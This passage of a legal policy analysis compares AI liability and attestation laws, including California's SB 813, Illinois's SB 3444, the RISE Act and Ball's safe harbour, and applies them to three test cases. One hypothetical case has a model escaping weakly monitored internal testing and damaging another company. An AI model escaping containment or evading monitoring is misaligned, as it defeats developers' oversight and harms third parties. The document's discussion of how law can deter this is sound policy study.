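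These limits weaken the case for regulating only at home, but they don't make domestic rules useless. The strongest models still come from American companies, which have staff, offices and customers that American law can reach. A check before release is especially valuable when a domestic developer plans to publish a model's weights, because afterward no one can keep the model from the public. But blocking the model would prevent less harm if foreign models of similar ability were already available.

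### Advance rules in the three test cases

The rules on frontier models protect the distressed user least. SB 53 and the RAISE Act concern disasters that hurt more than 50 people, so a developer could comply with both without testing how its chatbot responds to someone considering self-harm. The EU rules may require the developer to report a serious injury that its model caused. A separate California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, is more useful because it requires operators to have a protocol for preventing self-harm content and lets people injured by a violation sue. However, a court might have to decide whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a companion.

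In the misuse case, the state laws may not apply. They cover cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that the criminal directs step by step may fall outside the definition, even if it injures enough people to meet the law's threshold. The EU's Code of Practice treats help with cyberattacks as a systemic risk, so a developer that follows it has to test for that risk before release. An approval rule could protect the hospital's patients even better if the regulator recognised the danger and the criminal had no access to an equally capable model.

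In the internal-test case, approval before release would come too late. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover internal use, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. But nobody has to inspect the test environment before the model runs in it. Evaluators working inside the developer, as Amodei and the SAFE AI Act propose, might notice weak containment or missing monitoring in time. The SAFE AI Act could also help the damaged company recover its losses, because the developer would be liable for its model's unintended actions.

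## Laws that tie liability to attestation

A legislature can let developers release untested models but make them pay more if those models cause harm. The lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed such a law in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). A new federal agency would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Anyone who sold an uncertified system would ordinarily face strict liability for the harm it caused, while the maker of a certified system would be liable only if the victim proved negligence. If several companies were liable for an uncertified system, the victim could recover full damages from any of them. If the companies found negligent over a certified system could not pay, the victim could claim the shortfall from the agency.

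Later proposals mostly leave uncertified developers under the ordinary law and offer certified ones something better. How much better varies a great deal.

| Design | Effect of an attestation in court | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The jury may take it into account | California's SB 813, as enacted |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes the developer took care, or is not liable, until the claimant shows otherwise | SB 813 in mid-2025; bills in Ohio and Minnesota |
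| Safe harbour | The claim fails, with some exceptions | Ball's proposal; Illinois's SB 3444; the federal RISE Act |
| Tougher liability without one | The developer avoids strict liability or extra damages | Scherer's and Ramakrishnan's proposals |

### Attestation as evidence of care

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, has the mildest design. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

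A court could probably have admitted that evidence anyway, so SB 813 changes little about liability. In practice, it would add a list of qualified auditors and recognised standards, which would make an audit more credible to a jury. The act does not make anyone liable solely for failing to meet a standard. Negligence per se and the EU's presumption of defect are harsher on developers, but both depend on the developer breaking a mandatory rule, and SB 813's standards are voluntary.

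### A presumption of care

SB 813 originally offered much stronger protection from liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), explains that certification by a private body would have been a complete defence to claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defence would have covered businesses that used a certified system as well as its developer. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway. If the software was certified and a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

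In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace this defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The presumption would have fallen away if the court found that admissible evidence contradicted it. A claimant without such evidence would usually lose anyway, because claimants in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness. The presumption might have mattered most to a claimant whose only evidence of the developer's carelessness was the chatbot's behaviour.

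Ohio's House Bill 628 would create a broader presumption, against liability itself, for injuries and property damage caused by a verified model, according to a summary by the Ohio Legislature. That wording could cover product liability claims, which often don't depend on how careful the developer was. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 628, Fiscal Note* confirms that verification would be voluntary and that the incentive would be protection from lawsuits. Fathom testified for the bill in March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026).

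A Minnesota bill, HF 4544, ties its presumption more closely to what the certificate covers. According to the summary on the bill-tracking site track.mn, the presumption applies only if the injury arose from a risk the verifier was licensed to check and the product belonged to a market the licence covered. A cybersecurity certificate would therefore not protect a developer whose chatbot encouraged self-harm. Texas has a similar rule for products generally. It presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk, but the claimant can overcome this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer misled the government.

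SB 813 stalled in 2025. Lawyers for injured consumers had objected to its legal protection, while the California Chamber of Commerce, whose members might have benefited from that protection, had objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to keeping industry out of the certifying bodies. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported in October that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, would try again with a different kind of legal protection. The presumption disappears from the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) when the 2026 rewriting begins.

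Other states have been just as cautious. Virginia passed a law in April 2026 that orders a study of independent verifiers (Fathom, 2026). Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot, according to a later Fathom release.

### Ball's safe harbour for misuse

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the most detailed argument for a full safe harbour. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier.

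Under Ball's scheme, a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. Developers could opt in to one of these bodies and undergo an annual audit. In return, a certified developer would be immune from tort claims when a user misused its model to hurt someone. The developer would lose this immunity if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdrew the certificate. The immunity would not cover claims under consumer-protection and other statutes, or claims over models that the developer ran itself.

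Ball compares frontier models to telephones and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and nobody would sue a power company because a criminal used its electricity. Intelligence has even more uses than electricity, so Ball thinks almost any misuse of it is foreseeable in some sense. He also expects claimants to pursue whoever has the most money. If a start-up built a badly protected agent on an Anthropic model and the agent caused harm, claimants would sue Anthropic, however little it had contributed.

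The comparison is imperfect. A phone company only carries what the caller says, but a model can write the fraudulent script, and a developer that offers the model as a service may be able to see the request. Negligence law can also protect ordinary useful abilities without protecting everything else, as in Ramakrishnan's example of the programming lessons. As Ball acknowledges, many of the industries that have this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas a frontier developer could decline his scheme.

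Ball would accept weaker versions of the safe harbour. It could cover harm only up to a certain amount, such as $500 million of property damage, above which the developer would get only a presumption of care, or no protection. Developers would then still face the threat of liability for the disasters that testing is most needed to prevent.

### Illinois's SB 3444 and the federal RISE Act

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers only from claims over "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from something the model does without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it.

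A developer would not be liable for such a harm unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report summarising its test results. The developer could write both documents itself, without using an outside evaluator. It could skip them for a model it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. Agreeing to follow the EU's Code of Practice, or giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, could also satisfy the requirements.

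A merely careless developer could therefore be liable for a disaster with 99 victims but escape liability for one with 100. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose strict liability at almost the same threshold. The requirement to follow the protocol also ends at release, so a developer that later neglected to monitor its users might keep its protection from liability.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying that the bill focused on reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic opposed it, and one of its executives, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). His description overstates the protection, because the bill keeps liability for recklessness, but the conditions for protection were easy to meet.

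The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that the bill went to a panel on AI and social media in February and had not moved by April. Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, in July, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the law goes further than California's and New York's by requiring an independent audit every year. These audits check whether a large developer has complied with the law, so a developer with a dangerous model could still pass one.

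US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would protect a developer from civil claims over its AI system's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, relies on the system while serving a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and the specification that governs the model's behaviour, and keep both up to date. A developer that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct would lose the protection. One advantage over SB 3444 is that the injured client could still sue the professional. Like SB 3444, however, the bill rewards disclosure and does not require the model to pass any test.

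### Extra damages and personal liability

A legislature could instead leave attesting developers under the ordinary law and make the others pay more. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that loses a tort case if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to check periodically for the kind of risk that caused the harm. The money could go to the claimant or to the government. The law could also make the developer's officers and directors personally compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

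Another of Ramakrishnan's options would apply similar penalties to a developer that omitted a precaution used by at least one comparable developer, if the omission plausibly contributed to a catastrophe. The most careful company would then set the benchmark for the rest. A claimant who could show only a 40% chance that the precaution would have averted the disaster might also have a stronger case under this rule than under ordinary law, because the rule requires a plausible link rather than a probable one.

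Directors couldn't pay for a $200 billion disaster, but the prospect of losing their homes and savings might change how they vote on a release. The law would have to stop the company and its insurers from paying on their behalf, or most of the threat would disappear.

Ramakrishnan still doubts that such measures would overcome developers' reluctance to investigate. Extra damages also add no deterrence if ordinary damages would already bankrupt the company.

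### When a certificate pays for itself

Suppose a large developer's new model has a 0.5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, which makes the expected harm $50 million. A rigorous certificate costs $20 million, including the testing and repairs, and cuts the chance to 0.2%. Society is better off with the certificate, because the total expected cost falls from $50 million to $40 million.

In this hypothetical case, victims normally have a 50% chance of winning in court against a developer with no certificate, so the developer expects to pay $25 million in damages. A rigorous certificate lowers the victims' chance to 40% if the law treats it as evidence, 20% if it creates a presumption, and zero if it gives a safe harbour. Under a rule like Scherer's, an uncertified developer always pays, while a certified one has the usual 50% chance of losing.

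The developer may also be able to buy an easy certificate, which costs $1 million and does nothing to reduce the risk. A jury would give it no weight as evidence, but the law gives its holder the same presumption, safe harbour or relief from strict liability as the rigorous one. The table adds the price of each certificate to the damages the developer expects to pay.

| Legal effect | No certificate | Rigorous certificate | Easy certificate |
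|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | $25 million | $28 million | $26 million |
| Presumption | $25 million | $24 million | $11 million |
| Safe harbour | $25 million | $20 million | $1 million |
| Strict liability if uncertified | $50 million | $30 million | $26 million |

If only rigorous certificates are available, the developer buys one under every rule except the first. Attesting pays as long as the certificate costs less than it saves the developer in damages, which is $17 million when the certificate is only evidence, $21 million under the presumption, $25 million under the safe harbour and $40 million under Scherer's rule. Since the certificate prevents $30 million of expected harm, Scherer's rule could induce the developer to buy one that costs more than the harm it prevents.

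Once an easy certificate is available, the developer never buys the rigorous one. The safe harbour produces the worst result, because the developer pays $1 million and the victims bear the whole $50 million of expected harm. Scherer's rule does less damage, since victims can still sue a certified developer for negligence. If the certificate is only evidence, the developer buys neither kind, and the victims are no better or worse off than without the law.

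### How approval affects claims over drugs and medical devices

American courts already have to decide how much protection from liability an official safety review should give. For medical devices, federal law stops states from imposing safety requirements that differ from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court rejected claims over the design and labelling of a balloon catheter that had burst in a patient's coronary artery, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had put the catheter through full premarket approval.

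In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), by contrast, the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared only because it was substantially equivalent to an older device. The agency spent about 20 hours on average on a clearance of this kind, compared with about 1,200 on a full approval. Even after full approval, a patient can sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's requirements.

Drug companies get less protection from approval than device makers do. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. Although the FDA had approved the drug and its label, the Supreme Court let her claim for inadequate warnings stand because the company could have strengthened the label without waiting for the agency. The Court also observed that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, especially as new risks emerge after approval.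 A 1995 Michigan law barred most suits over approved drugs, but the state repealed it in 2023.

Frontier models resemble drugs in that developers know more than their examiners and people discover new dangers after release. Most outside evaluations of models so far are closer to the 20-hour clearance than to full approval. Both points favour treating an AI certificate as evidence, or at most as a presumption, until the reviews become much deeper. Even then, Ball's private certifiers would lack two of the FDA's strengths. A drug manufacturer can't choose a more lenient regulator or sell a new drug that the FDA has refused to approve.

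### Certifiers that compete on leniency

Certifiers that depend on fees have a reason to lower their standards, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers under the original SB 813 might do so to attract clients. Ball proposes letting the government revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. If a certifier overlooked one company's dangerous model, its other clients could lose their protection too, so careful companies should avoid lax certifiers.

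In the worked example, the developer would still prefer the easy certificate under a safe harbour unless it expected revocation to remove its protection in more than 76% of disasters. The revocation would also have to apply to the disaster that exposed the certifier, or the victims of that disaster would gain nothing. With so few frontier developers, one certifier might cover most of the industry, and the government might then hesitate to expose several companies to lawsuits because of one company's failure.

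SB 813, as enacted, lets auditors charge market rates but forbids payments that depend on the result. This removes the most direct way to pressure an auditor, but a dissatisfied developer can still hire another auditor the next year. The factory experiment in Gujarat suggests that assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund would work better.

### Developers that meet a weak standard

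An honest certifier can still apply a poor standard. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the original SB 813, argued that courts already let a company point to its compliance with a good standard, and that compliance with a bad one should not defeat an injured person's claim. Fathom wants experts to define reasonable care in advance and keep the definition current, so that companies have clear and affordable ways to meet it.

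Fathom has a point, because a court's later judgment does little to help a developer that has to decide now which tests to run. But the case for giving certificates much legal force depends on having experts who know what the tests should be and auditors who can apply them. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called today's AI auditing system "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A presumption like the one in Texas, which fails when the standard was inadequate, would give developers some certainty without making victims bear the losses from a certifier's mistakes.

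### Victims left without compensation

Under a full safe harbour, someone injured by a criminal's misuse of a certified model could sue the criminal, who probably can't pay or can't be found, but not the developer. Ball points out that tort law compensates people inefficiently, since only about half the money reaches victims. The federal programme for vaccine injuries delivers about 85%, but it pays injured people from a fund, which Ball's scheme lacks.

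A legislature could add a compensation fund financed by a levy on certified developers. In the worked example, the rigorous certificate under a safe harbour saves the developer $5 million, so the developer would forgo certification if the levy were higher than that. The remaining expected harm is $20 million, so the fund could cover at most a quarter of it. Full compensation would require public money or a compulsory scheme.

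### The cost for small developers

A safety evaluation may cost nearly as much for a small company's model as for a large one's. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. That figure excludes the investigators' time. Smaller companies may also lack the staff to keep up with different liability rules in every state, according to AI Frontiers.

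One reply is that certification would be voluntary, so it would keep nobody out of the market. This is more convincing for Ball's scheme, which leaves uncertified developers' liability unchanged, than for Scherer's, which would expose them to strict liability. Ball also expects some certifiers to specialise in start-ups or open-weight models, with standards to suit them.

Small developers also have less to gain from legal protection. If the developer in the worked example had only $1 billion in assets, its expected damages without a certificate would be $2.5 million, so even a complete safe harbour would not persuade it to spend $20 million on certification. Yet its model would be just as dangerous. A voluntary scheme therefore works best on companies with more assets to lose in a lawsuit.

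### Attestation and liability in the three test cases

Whether Ball's safe harbour covers the user case depends largely on what counts as misuse. It is meant to protect developers when people use a model to harm others, but a developer might argue that the distressed user had misused the chatbot. OpenAI has argued this about Adam Raine in defending against his parents' lawsuit. A statute could avoid the dispute by limiting the protection to injuries to third parties. SB 3444 would not apply to a single injury, and the RISE Act would not apply because no professional was involved.

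The developer in the misuse case made no attestation, so neither a safe harbour like Ball's nor SB 3444 would protect it. If it had attested, the patients would lose the most from a safe harbour like Ball's, which would block their claim unless the developer had been at least grossly negligent. SB 3444 would probably not block the claim, because a human directed the attack and the harm to one hospital might be too small. Under Scherer's rule, the patients would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to show that this model contributed to the attack.

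Most of these laws would do little about the internal-test case. Ball would expressly preserve claims over a model that escapes from its developer, and Scherer aimed strict liability at systems offered commercially. Ramakrishnan's extra damages fit the case better because they depend on whether the company employed independent investigators, not on whether a particular model had a certificate. A developer that had let outsiders inspect its test environment would avoid them, but it would still have to compensate the other company if its carelessness let the model escape.
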